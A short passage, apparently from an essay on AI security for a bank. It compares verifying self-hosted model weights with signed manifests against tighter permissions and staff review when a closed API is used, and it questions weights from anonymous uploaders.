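The choice also depends on who runs the model. If the bank runs it on its own servers, it can verify a signed manifest with a few days' work, so it has little reason to delay that while it designs access limits. RAND's controls for model weights include restricted access and separate networks as well as hashes and digital signatures. With a closed API, the bank has few ways to verify the model, so extra money is better spent on tighter permissions and staff who review high-value decisions. If the weights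 come from an anonymous uploader, the bank should first ask whether it needs that model.
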